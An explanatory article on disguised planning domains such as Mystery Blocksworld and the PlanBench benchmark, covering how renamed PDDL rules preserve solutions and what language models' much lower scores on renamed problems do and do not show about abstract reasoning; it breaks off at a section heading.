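# Disguised planning domains as a test of abstract reasoning in language models

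## Planning problems and the origin of disguised domains

A planning problem asks for a sequence of actions that turns one situation into another, such as scattered blocks into a particular stack. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) write these problems as formal rules, which work just as well after someone replaces every name in them with an unrelated word. A disguised planning domain is a set of planning rules after that replacement. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used these disguises to test language models, which are programs like GPT-4 that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words so far. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the web, including plenty about stacking, carrying and putting things down. So a model may solve a block-stacking problem by working from the given rules or by relying on what the words usually mean, and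 researchers use the disguise to try to tell which.

### The rules of Blocksworld

Most of this research uses one domain, Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) traces the domain to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 program. SHRDLU took a typed English command, called a planner to work out the moves and displayed the result.

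A planning domain consists of predicates and actions. A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of the objects at a given moment. Blocksworld has five: a block is clear (nothing sits on it), a block is on the table, a block is on another block, the hand is holding a block, and the hand is empty. A state is everything that is true at one moment, and actions change the state. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The four actions below follow the full definition in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024).

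| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | holding x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty |
| put-down x | holding x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear |
| unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty |

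Put-down exactly reverses pick-up, and stack reverses unstack. A bad move in Blocksworld therefore costs time but never ruins the problem.

A planning problem is a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩ consisting of a domain D, an initial state I and a goal G. Let s be the set of facts that are currently true. An action a with preconditions pre(a) is available when pre(a) ⊆ s. Taking it produces the state (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a), where add(a) is the set of facts the action makes true and del(a) is the set it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is available when it is taken and every fact in G is true at the end. This definition does not depend on the names given to the facts.

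*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez et al., 2023) gives a small example. A blue block sits on an orange one, and a red and a yellow block sit separately on the table. The goal is to have orange on blue. The hand can't pick up orange first because blue is on top of it, so the plan starts by unstacking blue. The hand must be empty before it can pick up another block, so it puts blue down, then picks up orange and stacks it on blue. These four actions reach the goal without moving the red or yellow block.

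Three blocks are enough to make a harder problem. Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A solver who puts A on B first has to take it off again to move B, and one who starts by putting B on C buries A under two blocks. The solver has to work on both halves of the goal together, moving C to the table, then putting B on C, and then putting A on B. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman's 1973 work. It arises because actions make facts false as well as true, as the last column of the table shows, and a plan may still need a fact that an action has just made false.

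Finding a plan is easy if its length doesn't matter, but finding the shortest plan is harder. A planner can always put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. With five blocks, this never takes more than 16 actions.

### Planners, validators and prompts

Planning researchers write domains and problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In PDDL the put-down action looks like this:

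```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (holding ?x)
  :effect (and (not (holding ?x)) (handempty)
               (clear ?x) (ontable ?x)))
```

The question mark introduces a variable, which here can be any block, and "not" precedes a fact that becomes false. The domain goes in one file and the objects, initial state and goal of a particular problem go in another, so the same domain file can be used with any number of problems. The Yale Center for Computational Vision and Control (1998) published the manual for PDDL, the problem language of that year's planning competition, hoping that a common notation would encourage researchers to measure planners on standard sets of problems.

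A classical planner is a program that takes the two files and searches for a plan. Fast Downward, by Malte Helmert, appears most often in this literature. Such planners are domain-independent, meaning that their code contains nothing specific to blocks or trucks. Fast Downward treats "ontable" as an arbitrary label, so any other string would work as well.

A validator checks a plan that already exists. VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox published in 2004, takes a domain, a problem and a proposed plan, and uses the rules to determine whether the plan works and where it fails. It accepts any plan that works, even one with unnecessary steps. In one example from *PlanBench*, by Valmeekam and colleagues, the shortest plan has four actions, but GPT-4 wrote one with six, moving a red block to the table unnecessarily. This plan passed the ordinary task, which asks for any valid plan, but failed a separate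 task that asks for an optimal one.

A prompt is the text a language model responds to. A zero-shot prompt contains the rules and the problem but no worked example, and a one-shot prompt adds one other problem with its plan. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed) to write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first reasoning model that researchers tried on disguised domains.

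### McDermott's Mystery domain

Disguised planning domains predate the language models now tested on them. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, gathered the problems for the first international planning competition, held in Pittsburgh in June 1998. He asked the entrants for problems and built some himself, including a domain called Mystery.

Mystery is a delivery problem. Vehicles carry cargo from place to place, each move uses a unit of fuel, and no action restores it. A planner can therefore strand its cargo for good, which can't happen in Blocksworld. But the names of the predicates and actions have nothing to do with vehicles, cargo or fuel. *AIPS Competitions*, a later account of the 1998 and 2000 contests, calls them "semantically useless". The competition also included Mprime, which has the same names and one extra action for moving fuel between locations, and Logistics, an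 ordinary delivery domain with undisguised names.

Later writers describe the purpose of the disguise in two ways. Torralba and Croitoru's lecture notes, *Planning Systems and the IPC*, say the names were there to keep developers from understanding the domain. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), who borrowed the device for language models, say in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that McDermott wanted to check whether the planners were "truly domain independent". The two accounts are compatible. A classical planner attaches no meaning to words, so the names cannot mislead it, but a programmer who recognizes a trucking problem can add a trick that works only for trucks. Hiding the subject matter made this harder. Contestants did have time for such changes. According to ICAPS's *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, which preserves the original results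 page, they had two or three days to run their planners on the first round's problems, and the organizers intended this as a time for last-minute tuning.

Five planners entered the 1998 competition. In the larger track of the first round, 52 of the 140 problems were not solved by any planner that tried them. McDermott (2000) concluded in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* that the event had partly achieved its goals by confirming substantial progress in some subfields of planning and allowing qualitative comparisons between algorithms.

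### From planners to language models

In 1998 McDermott wanted to stop programmers from using what they knew about the words' meanings. With a language model, the program being tested has itself learned how people use the words. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, mostly at Arizona State University, saw that disguised domains could therefore be used to test abstract reasoning in language models.

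By 2022 several groups had reported that language models could plan, but most had used everyday tasks, such as moving things around a kitchen, with no agreed set of rules. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (February 2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues point out that human judges then tend to give a plausible-sounding plan the benefit of the doubt, even if nobody could carry it out. To avoid this, they put a full planning domain into the prompt and used a validator to check the plans.

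This fixed the scoring but did not show how a model had arrived at a correct plan. The prompt states that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block, but a model could easily have learned this from ordinary English or from the many descriptions of Blocksworld in textbooks and papers. In an appendix to the February paper, Valmeekam and colleagues therefore ask whether the models are performing abstract reasoning or using common-sense knowledge, "such as the meaning of the action/predicate names". To find out, they replaced the names with misleading words in one version and random strings in another. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) likens the renamed versions to the wug test, a 1958 experiment in which Jean Berko asked children for the plural of "wug" and other invented words. A child who answers "wugs" can't have remembered the word and must have applied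 a rule.

Valmeekam and colleagues made a new disguised domain, Mystery Blocksworld, out of Blocksworld. They considered using McDermott's own Mystery domain, which was already disguised, but chose Blocksworld "for better comparison of results" because they had already tested the models on the plain version. If a model fails on Mystery, the cause may be the odd names or the fuel limits, and the score alone doesn't show which. Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems as plain Blocksworld, with the same solutions under other names, so a difference between the two scores can't be due to one set of planning problems being harder than the other.

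The group first released its benchmark in 2022 and later named it PlanBench. In the 2023 paper of that name, Valmeekam and colleagues explain that common-sense tasks make it hard to tell whether a model is planning or merely retrieving what it knows about the world, and that researchers needed a systematic test that could distinguish the two. PlanBench covers eight tasks. The most relevant here is producing a valid plan, and others include checking a given plan, predicting the state that a series of actions leads to, and replanning after an unexpected event. The benchmark started with Blocksworld, Logistics, and disguised versions of both, for a total of about 26,250 prompts. The group also supplied code for disguising other domains with any names a researcher chooses.

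The part that other researchers cite most is a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems, each with a disguised counterpart. According to Valmeekam and colleagues' 2024 paper on o1, the problems have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps, and most can be solved in eight steps or fewer. The group produced them with a random generator from the planning competitions and let it vary the goals, so that in some problems the parts of the goal interfere with each other, as in the Sussman anomaly.

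These problems are small for a planner. Five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements on a table, and Fast Downward solved all 600 problems, disguised or not, in an average of about a quarter of a second each. The size of the search is therefore unlikely to explain a model's failure. But a high score shows competence only on small problems, so the group added 110 larger ones in 2024, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps.

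A program translates each of the 600 problems from PDDL into English using fixed templates, with one sentence pattern for each predicate and action. The prompt gives the rules, then the worked example if there is one, then the problem. A second program turns the model's answer back into formal actions, and VAL checks them against the rules. If the second program can't extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong. Researchers can also give the model the PDDL itself, but the models of 2023 and 2024 did better in English, and the group's standard figures for them come from the English prompts.

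Other groups have since adopted the method and changed the details. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), the model receives the rules in PDDL, with "pred7" in place of "on" and "act3" in place of "stack", and gets no hint that the names have been replaced.

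## What a disguise changes and what it keeps

A disguise is a one-to-one map from old names to new ones, which a researcher applies everywhere the old names occur. In the best-known disguise of Blocksworld, "on" becomes "craves" and "stack" becomes "overcome" in the rules, the initial state, the goal and any worked example. Obadinma and Zhu (2026) define this formally in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*. They collect the names of the actions, predicates and objects, plus any descriptive words such as colors, into a vocabulary Γ, and a function f maps Γ to a new vocabulary. They then replace every old name with its new one and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Each new name must be a single string without spaces.

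"One-to-one" means that two different names never get the same replacement. Suppose a disguise replaced both "clear" and "ontable" with "province". Picking up a block requires the block to be clear and on the table, and the hand to be empty. In the disguised version, the block would only have to be "province". A block at the bottom of a stack is on the table, so the hand could pull it out from under the others. The disguised problem would have plans that are invalid in the original. Obadinma and Zhu prevent this by drawing again when a replacement name comes up twice, or by using a generic numbered name instead. They also run a symbolic solver on every disguised problem before giving it to a language model.

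Leftover names and comments also give away the subject of a disguised domain. The disguised file printed in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* uses neutral symbols for its predicates and actions, but it opens with the comment "Blocks planning domain" and the domain's name is "mystery-blocks". A classical planner ignores both, whereas a language model receives them with the rest of the file. In their 2024 paper on o1, Valmeekam and colleagues disguised the domain's name too, using "xaji0y" for the random-string version.

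### Why the same plans work

Call the map σ. Applied to a fact, σ replaces the names in it, so σ(on b c) is "craves b c". Applied to a set of facts, it does this to each of them. The renamed version of an action a, written σ(a), has preconditions σ(pre(a)), makes the facts in σ(add(a)) true and makes those in σ(del(a)) false. Since σ never merges two facts into one, the following hold for any sets of facts A and B:

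- A ⊆ B exactly when σ(A) ⊆ σ(B)
- σ(A ∪ B) = σ(A) ∪ σ(B)
- σ(A ∖ B) = σ(A) ∖ σ(B)

The rule for unions would hold even for a careless map. The other two need the map to be one-to-one.

The plain and disguised problems stay in matching states as a plan and its disguised version are carried out one action at a time. The plain problem starts in the state I and the disguised problem starts in σ(I). If the plain problem has reached a state s and the disguised one has reached σ(s), action a is available in s when pre(a) ⊆ s. By the rule for subsets, this happens exactly when σ(pre(a)) ⊆ σ(s), which is the condition for σ(a) to be available in the disguised problem. Taking a produces (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a), and taking σ(a) produces (σ(s) ∖ σ(del(a))) ∪ σ(add(a)). By the rules for unions and differences, the disguised result is the plain result with its names replaced. The two problems are therefore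 in matching states again, and the same reasoning applies to the next action.

When the plan ends, every fact in G is true in the plain problem if and only if every fact in σ(G) is true in the disguised one. So a sequence of actions solves the plain problem if and only if its renamed copy solves the disguised one.

Each reachable state has exactly one counterpart, so the original and disguised problems have the same number of reachable states. With four blocks there are 125, of which 73 have an empty hand and 52 have a block in the hand. A plan and its renamed copy contain the same number of actions, so the shortest plans are equally long. A problem with no solution still has none after renaming. This applies to the 100 unsolvable problems that Valmeekam and colleagues made to test o1 by adding one fact that made each goal impossible, such as requiring d on c as well as c on d.

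We can picture a planning problem as a network, with a point for each state and an arrow for each action that leads from one state to another. The disguise changes the labels but not the points or arrows. Fast Downward, a classical planner, searches this network, so it was just as fast on the disguised problems as on the plain ones.

The equivalence also lets researchers check a model's plan either by running a validator on the disguised rules or by translating the plan back and checking it against the original rules. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, a program first confirms that each action name belongs to the disguised domain, then maps the plan back to the original names and simulates it.

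All of this applies to a problem and its own renamed copy, but a collection of plain problems and a different collection of disguised ones can still differ in difficulty. The main Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld collections in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* were drawn separately at random, with 200 problems each. A search with a fixed budget solved 126 of the plain problems and 133 of the disguised ones, so the usable sets also differ in size. The paper therefore bases its conclusions about renaming on a separate experiment that uses the same 40 problems at every stage.

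### One problem in three vocabularies

The earlier example with four colored blocks appears in all three vocabularies in the 2024 paper on o1. Call the red block a, the blue one b, the orange one c and the yellow one d. Block b is on c, while a, c and d are on the table, and the goal is to have c on b. These are the names that Valmeekam and colleagues use:

| Plain name | Deceptive name | Random string |
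|---|---|---|
| pick-up | attack | u64y1a9apusmslxb |
| put-down | succumb | kip9uw781pv62umn |
| stack | overcome | j4gv801gnu2it0yj |
| unstack | feast | wio5amhq7814n006 |
| clear | province | tv30k33pzoulq16w |
| ontable | planet | af9tse23ljclsqad |
| handempty | harmony | cql4o62p1yeke3ok |
| holding | pain | a46zhwykn6jvbabk |
| on | craves | b6e9q4r60gagvdcn |

The blocks need new names too, since the word "block" would reveal the subject by itself. The deceptive prompt uses "object a" to "object d", and the random-string prompt uses "object_0" to "object_3" in the same order. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), which uses the same deceptive names, lists "object" as the replacement for "block".

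In deceptive names, the initial state is that b craves c, there is harmony, a, c and d are planet, and a, b and d are province. The goal is that c craves b. The plan has four actions:

| Plain action | Deceptive action | State afterwards, in deceptive names |
|---|---|---|
| unstack b c | feast b c | pain b; planet a, c, d; province a, c, d |
| put-down b | succumb b | harmony; planet a, b, c, d; province a, b, c, d |
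| pick-up c | attack c | pain c; planet a, b, d; province a, b, d |
| stack c b | overcome c b | c craves b; harmony; planet a, b, d; province a, c, d |

Someone who has never heard of Blocksworld could check this plan from the rules. Feasting b from c requires that b craves c, that b is province and that there is harmony, and all three are true at the start. The action makes those three facts false and makes pain b and province c true. The next move toward the goal would be to attack c, but attacking requires harmony, so b must succumb first. In the plain version, the hand must put down the blue block before it picks up the orange one.

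With random strings, the same plan looks like this:

```
wio5amhq7814n006 object_1 object_2
kip9uw781pv62umn object_1
u64y1a9apusmslxb object_2
j4gv801gnu2it0yj object_2 object_1
```

The preview version of o1 found the plan in all three vocabularies. With the deceptive names, it correctly listed the preconditions and effects of each action. Its commentary was less accurate with the random strings. It said the first action "reverses the relationship" between the two objects, but the rules contain no such reversal. Under the rules, object_1 stops being on object_2 and ends up in the hand. The plan is still valid, and a validator does not check the commentary.

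A single error in the rules can break the equivalence. Suppose someone omitted "Province object" from the facts that overcome makes true when copying the deceptive rules. A block that has just been stacked would then not become clear again. Take three blocks on the table and the goal of a on b and b on c. The Blocksworld plan is to pick up b, stack it on c, pick up a and stack it on b. The disguised version fails at the last action, which requires b to be province, because the attack on b made that fact false and no later action restored it. A model that followed the miscopied rules exactly would have to reject a plan that is correct in Blocksworld.

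*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026), which presents twenty namings of Blocksworld, contains a less serious mistake. Its list pairs "holding" with "craves" and "on" with "pain", but its printed prompt pairs "holding" with "pain" and "on" with "craves". Either pairing would work as a disguise if used consistently. The mistake is probably in the list's column headings, since the other entries under "holding" include "illuminates", "fractures" and "orbits", which are verbs that connect two things, as "on" does.

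### Misleading words, random strings and other choices

The equivalence holds for every one-to-one map, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of names over another, but the choice could matter a great deal for a language model. Plain names come with patterns of English usage that happen to match the rules. For example, Obadinma and Zhu note that people who pick up an object are usually then holding it. Replacing all the names removes this help, whatever the new names are, and the kinds of disguise differ mostly in what they put in its place.

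| Kind of name | pick-up | stack |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading words | attack | overcome |
| Random strings | tltezi | deesdu |
| Neutral symbols | act1 | act3 |
| Invented words | flixate | chonder |

Misleading words bring their own associations. "Feast" suggests eating, but here it names the action of lifting one block off another. Such associations can even prevent a model from answering. When Valmeekam and colleagues tried the deceptive version on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, they got no plans to score because a safety filter rated the probability of dangerous content as medium and blocked the output.

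But some of these words fit the rules rather well. Attacking an object ends harmony and causes pain, and succumbing ends the pain and restores harmony, which is roughly what an English speaker would guess without reading the rules. "Province" and "planet" give no such help. The standard deceptive naming therefore mixes helpful and unhelpful words, and a model could occasionally predict an effect correctly from a word's ordinary meaning, even though that meaning is wrong here.

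Other namings are more consistent in theme. Kharlapenko and colleagues have one in which the four actions are plant, harvest, nurture and prune, and another with prosecute, acquit, testify and appeal. A model might therefore apply what it has learned about gardens or courts, including the usual order of events. Another naming in the same collection nearly reverses the rules by calling picking up "release", putting down "grasp", stacking "separate" and unstacking "combine". This is an odd case for the usual definition of a deceptive disguise, because the words do relate to the rules, by contradicting them.

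Random strings avoid this problem because they have no ordinary meaning, but they are harder to copy. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common word takes one or two tokens (Kharlapenko and colleagues give "att" and "ack" for "attack"), while a string like "af9tse23ljclsqad" usually takes many more. The model has to reproduce the whole string each time it writes the action or fact. The letter l and the digit 1 both occur in these names, and confusing them produces a name that doesn't exist in the domain. A strict checker then rejects the plan, even if the model chose the right action. The random strings in the table above have only six letters each, so they should be easier to copy than the sixteen-character strings used for o1.

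Neutral symbols such as "pred7" and "act3" are easier still to copy. Their prefixes distinguish predicates from actions, but the layout of a PDDL file already does that. Their main weakness is probably that they look so similar. "Pred1" and "pred7" differ by one character, and a model that confuses them still writes a name that exists, so the error looks like a misunderstanding of the rules.

Invented words are closer to the wug test. They are pronounceable, and their endings can suggest a part of speech. "Flixate" looks like a verb, and "morkled", which stands for being on the table, looks like an adjective. The sentences in the prompt therefore stay fairly readable even though these words have no dictionary meaning. An invented word can still carry a little meaning if it resembles a real one, as with the word for "clear", "thristy", which is "thirsty" with two letters swapped.

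A researcher can also rename only some of the vocabulary. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* replaces 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the action and predicate names with meaningless tokens. The remaining names map to themselves, so the map is still one-to-one and the plans still correspond, as long as no new name duplicates a remaining one. Partial renaming can show whether a model's score falls gradually or all at once.

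The percentage is a rough measure of how much help a disguise removes, though, because two disguises that change the same number of names can leave very different clues. Blocksworld has nine names, so 25% means two or three of them, and some are more informative than others. If "stack" stays and "on" becomes "pred7", a reader can see from the rules that stacking x on y makes "pred7 x y" true, and can easily guess what "pred7" means. If "stack" is renamed too, the meaning is harder to guess.

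### PlanBench's obfuscator program

PlanBench's program for making new disguises, obfuscator.py, needs a configuration file for the domain, according to the instructions from Valmeekam and colleagues. This file gives the location of the formal rules and an English template for each action and predicate, such as "move {} from {} to {}", where the braces mark where objects go.

By default, the program produces a deceptive disguise using words from a text file with one word per line. An option switches it to random strings. The user can supply a different word file, so invented words should work as well as real ones. The program's random choices depend on a seed, which defaults to 0 and which the user can change to get a new naming. Another group can recreate the same naming by using the same seed and word list. The program also writes a new configuration file for the disguised domain.

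Taking action names from a word list can produce strange English. A PlanBench dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, contains a deceptive version of Logistics whose six actions are paltry, sip, clip, wretched, memory and tightfisted. Most of these aren't verbs, so the prompt describes what must be true "to perform paltry action". PlanBench's standard deceptive naming for Blocksworld, which uses attack, succumb, overcome and feast, reads far more naturally.

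A new disguise is also useful once an old one has been public for some time. The deceptive Blocksworld names had been online for well over a year when o1 appeared, so its training data could have included them. Valmeekam and colleagues generated the sixteen-character strings to check whether the published names still disguised the domain.

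## What a lower score on the disguised version shows

In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 their 600 Blocksworld problems with the rules but no worked example, and it solved 210. With the deceptive names it solved one, and with random strings it solved none. Their argument from results like these has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Both versions of a problem have the same solutions.
2. A solver that used only the stated rules would do equally well on both.
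3. The model does much worse on the disguised version.
4. Therefore, the model's success on the plain version depends on the names.

Valmeekam and colleagues went on to conclude that success on the plain problems came from pattern matching, which they also call "approximate retrieval", and that the model cannot reason abstractly. Neither of these stronger conclusions follows from line 4 alone. A model might work through the rules but make more mistakes with unfamiliar words. Its success would then depend on the names even though it was reasoning.

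The first premise holds for any one-to-one renaming, as long as nobody miscopies the rules. A mistake like the one imagined in the previous section appears in a published prompt from a follow-up experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues. The rule for "overcome" makes pain true where it should make province true, and the next sentence makes pain false again. The rule is correct in the paper's main prompts, so the mistake probably didn't affect the scores above.

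### Results from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1

The figures below come from the version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that Valmeekam and colleagues presented at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference, and some differ from the February draft. Each entry is the number of problems solved out of 600, with prompts in English. The two Instruct models are versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and plain GPT-3.5 is the model behind the original ChatGPT.

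| Model and prompt | Plain | Deceptive | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, one example | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| InstructGPT-3, one example | 41 | 14 | 5 |
| InstructGPT-3.5, one example | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5, one example | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, one example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-4, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step example | 214 | 54 | no figure |

With 600 problems, chance could move a score of 35% by about four percentage points either way, so the third premise is safe for GPT-4. For GPT-3, the numbers are too small to support any conclusion.

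GPT-4 also scored far lower on the deceptive problems when the prompt contained the PDDL files. Without an example, it solved 106 plain problems and 3 deceptive ones. The two sets of files have the same layout, so differences in English phrasing can't explain this gap.

A year later, Valmeekam and colleagues published results for newer models in their paper on o1, using the same 600 problems and the deceptive names for the disguised version. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the best plain score without an example, 62.6%, but solved 0.8% of the disguised problems.

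| Model | Plain, no example | Disguised, no example | Plain, one example | Disguised, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | 284 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | 289 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 | 346 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 1 | 138 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 | 170 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 206 | 26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 205 | 0 | 76 | 15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 0 | 49 | 0 |

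Scores on plain Blocksworld rose a good deal between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, but scores on the disguised version did not. GPT-4, the oldest model in the table, had the highest disguised score. The newer models' gains on Blocksworld did not carry over to the same problems when the names were changed.

A worked example lowered the plain score of every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but raised the disguised score of every model except GPT-4o mini. The disguised scores may have risen because the example supplies an order of actions to copy. In the 2023 paper, the example plan for the disguised domain is feast, succumb, attack, overcome. GPT-4's printed answer to the next problem starts with the same four actions in the same order, in both the deceptive-name and random-string versions. The correct answer also uses that order, but with different objects. A model that copied the order and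 happened to choose the right objects would succeed without working anything out from the rules.

### Solvers that use the rules but make mistakes

Classical planners such as Fast Downward satisfy the second premise exactly. LPG, a planner that repairs flawed plans, needed an average of 15.8 search steps in both versions when it started from an empty plan.

These programs never misread a name. But a solver that uses only the stated rules can still make mistakes, by losing track of a fact or writing one name in place of another, and strange names could make such mistakes more common. People may well solve problems this way, so their scores on renamed problems matter to the argument.

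The second premise therefore needs an extra condition, that the solver handles the new names as accurately as the old ones. Without it, a lower score could mean that the model gets information from the plain names that the rules don't contain, or that it applies the rules less accurately when the names are strange. The conclusion in line 4 still holds, because the model's success depends on the names in both cases. But the common reading, that the model was relying on what the words mean, is correct only if the first explanation is true.

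Comparing the two kinds of disguise helps a little in choosing between the explanations. GPT-4 did about equally badly with misleading words and with hard-to-copy strings. Both disguises removed the plain names, and that is a simpler explanation than a different cause for each failure, though different causes are possible.

GPT-4 was sensitive to more than names, though. It solved 210 plain problems in English but only 106 in PDDL, with the same rules and names. A solver that used only the rules would have done equally well in both formats, so the gap is evidence against pure rule-following even without a disguise. It also suggests that some of the apparent dependence on meaning could be a more general difficulty with unfamiliar text.

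### Pattern matching and approximate retrieval

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their results "strongly suggest" that the models' planning performance is linked to pattern matching, since reasoning "should be robust to name change". Kambhampati (2024) develops this view in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* and calls what language models do approximate retrieval. A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model builds its answer word by word from patterns in its training text, so the answer can resemble many earlier texts without matching any of them.

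GPT-4 had done much better on Blocksworld than GPT-3, and Kambhampati's group wanted to know whether it had become better at planning or had just learned from more text. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?", which may have shown something about a candidate's thinking when it was first asked but now mostly shows whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. Renaming the actions and objects should make it harder to retrieve answers from training text without making the planning harder. GPT-4's score collapsed, so Kambhampati concluded that the improvement came from retrieval.

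But other explanations predict the same collapse. A model might use its knowledge of words like "on" and "clear" to understand the rules quickly and keep track of the state, and then really search for a plan. Without those words, the search would fail because the model could not track the state reliably. Retrieval and reasoning can also work together. Someone who multiplies 48 by 37 on paper recalls products like 8 × 7 from memory and combines them by a rule. If a teacher replaced the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols, most of us would make far more mistakes, but this wouldn't show that we had memorized the answer to 48 × 37.

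Evidence that doesn't depend on renaming strengthens the case for pattern matching. Valmeekam and colleagues took plain problems that InstructGPT-3 had solved and replaced the worked example in the prompt with a different one. Accuracy fell, and they took this as a sign that InstructGPT-3 was following the example and had not built a model of the domain. Accuracy would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because they had picked problems it had already solved.

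They also compared the problems GPT-4 solved with the full set. Problems with short solutions are usually easier for a planner that searches, but GPT-4 was not clearly better at them. They attribute this to the model predicting the next word in the same way regardless of how many steps the solution needs.

A third piece of evidence comes from another PlanBench task, in which Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a state and a list of actions and asked for the resulting state. The task used the plain names and required no search, only working out the effects of each action. GPT-4 got 191 of 600 right, or 32%. An answer with one missing fact was presumably marked wrong, so this figure may understate how much of each state GPT-4 got right. Even so, a system that planned by simulating the rules should do better on this task than on planning, and GPT-4 did slightly worse. I think this would be the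 best single argument for the pattern-matching conclusion if the scoring gave credit for each correct fact.

It is also unclear how much the word "retrieval" rules out. Kambhampati asks for "principled reasoning", and does not count a shortcut as reasoning unless the solver can establish from first principles that the shortcut is correct. A solver that usually applies the rules correctly but sometimes slips would fail this standard. Kambhampati also argues that a model which improves after training on planning problems has merely turned planning into retrieval from memory. If better scores on plain problems can always be explained as better retrieval, nearly all the evidence for reasoning has to come from the disguised score.

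### Inability to reason abstractly

At the end of the NeurIPS paper, Valmeekam and colleagues take GPT-4's failure on Mystery Blocksworld as a sign of models' "inability to reason in an abstract manner". This is a claim about what the models cannot do, so it needs more support than failure with one kind of prompt.

The prompt that produced the score of 1 in 600 ended with "Just give the actions in the plan," so GPT-4 had little opportunity to write down intermediate steps. The step-by-step prompt defined a correct plan, then went through the worked example action by action, listing the current state, why the action was available and the resulting state. GPT-4 had to answer in the same form. It solved 54 deceptive problems (9%) this way, compared with 26 after an ordinary example.

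The deceptive score doubled, which chance would not easily explain, while the plain score barely moved, from 206 to 214. Valmeekam and colleagues saw no significant improvement in these results, but writing out the states seems to have helped GPT-4 a little when the names gave no help.

GPT-4 still failed on 91% of the problems, and one printed answer shows how. Block a sits on b, d sits on c, and the goal is to have c on a. With plain names, GPT-4 tracked the state correctly through six actions and reached the goal. With deceptive names, it began by attacking d, which in Blocksworld means picking d up from the table. Its reason was that d was "planet", or on the table, but the initial facts put d on c. The state it wrote next contained neither of the original stacks. GPT-4 had misapplied a single rule before it needed to search.

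Feedback from a validator might have corrected such mistakes. In each domain, Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed and checked its plans with the validator VAL. They then told GPT-4 which action had failed and which of its preconditions were unmet, or which goals the plan had missed. GPT-4 could try again up to 15 times.

| Domain | Problems rescued, out of 50 | Average rounds of feedback when rescued |
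|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 | 3.68 |
| Logistics | 35 | 3.31 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 5 | 7.0 |

The disguised sample was, if anything, easier. It came from the 574 disguised problems that GPT-4 had failed, which is nearly the whole set, while the plain sample came from the 394 problems it had failed even with familiar names. The group concluded that GPT-4 cannot do well, even with feedback, unless it can find common-sense patterns in the domain.

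The 41 rescues are weaker evidence of understanding than they look. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) dropped the feedback and asked GPT-4 the same question repeatedly until a validator accepted an answer. This kept most of the gains across their tasks. GPT-4 may therefore have solved many of the plain problems by guessing again, with little help from the feedback.

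Repeated guessing helped less on the disguised problems. Stechly and colleagues report a score of 4% from a single answer and at most 14% from repeated ones. When GPT-4 had to judge its own plans, the score fell to zero. In the feedback experiment, if each of the 15 retries had had an independent 4.3% chance of success, GPT-4 would have used them to solve about half of the 50 problems, but it solved only a tenth that way. It failed repeatedly on most of the problems, so bad luck on a single attempt can't explain the low score.

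These results are good evidence that GPT-4 was poor at working from unfamiliar rules. They don't show that language models in general can't do it, and later models soon did much better. In September 2024, o1-preview solved 52.8% of the deceptive problems, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an "approximate reasoner". In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved none of the disguised problems and GPT-5 solved 152, though a high score has to be interpreted separately.

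### The translation test

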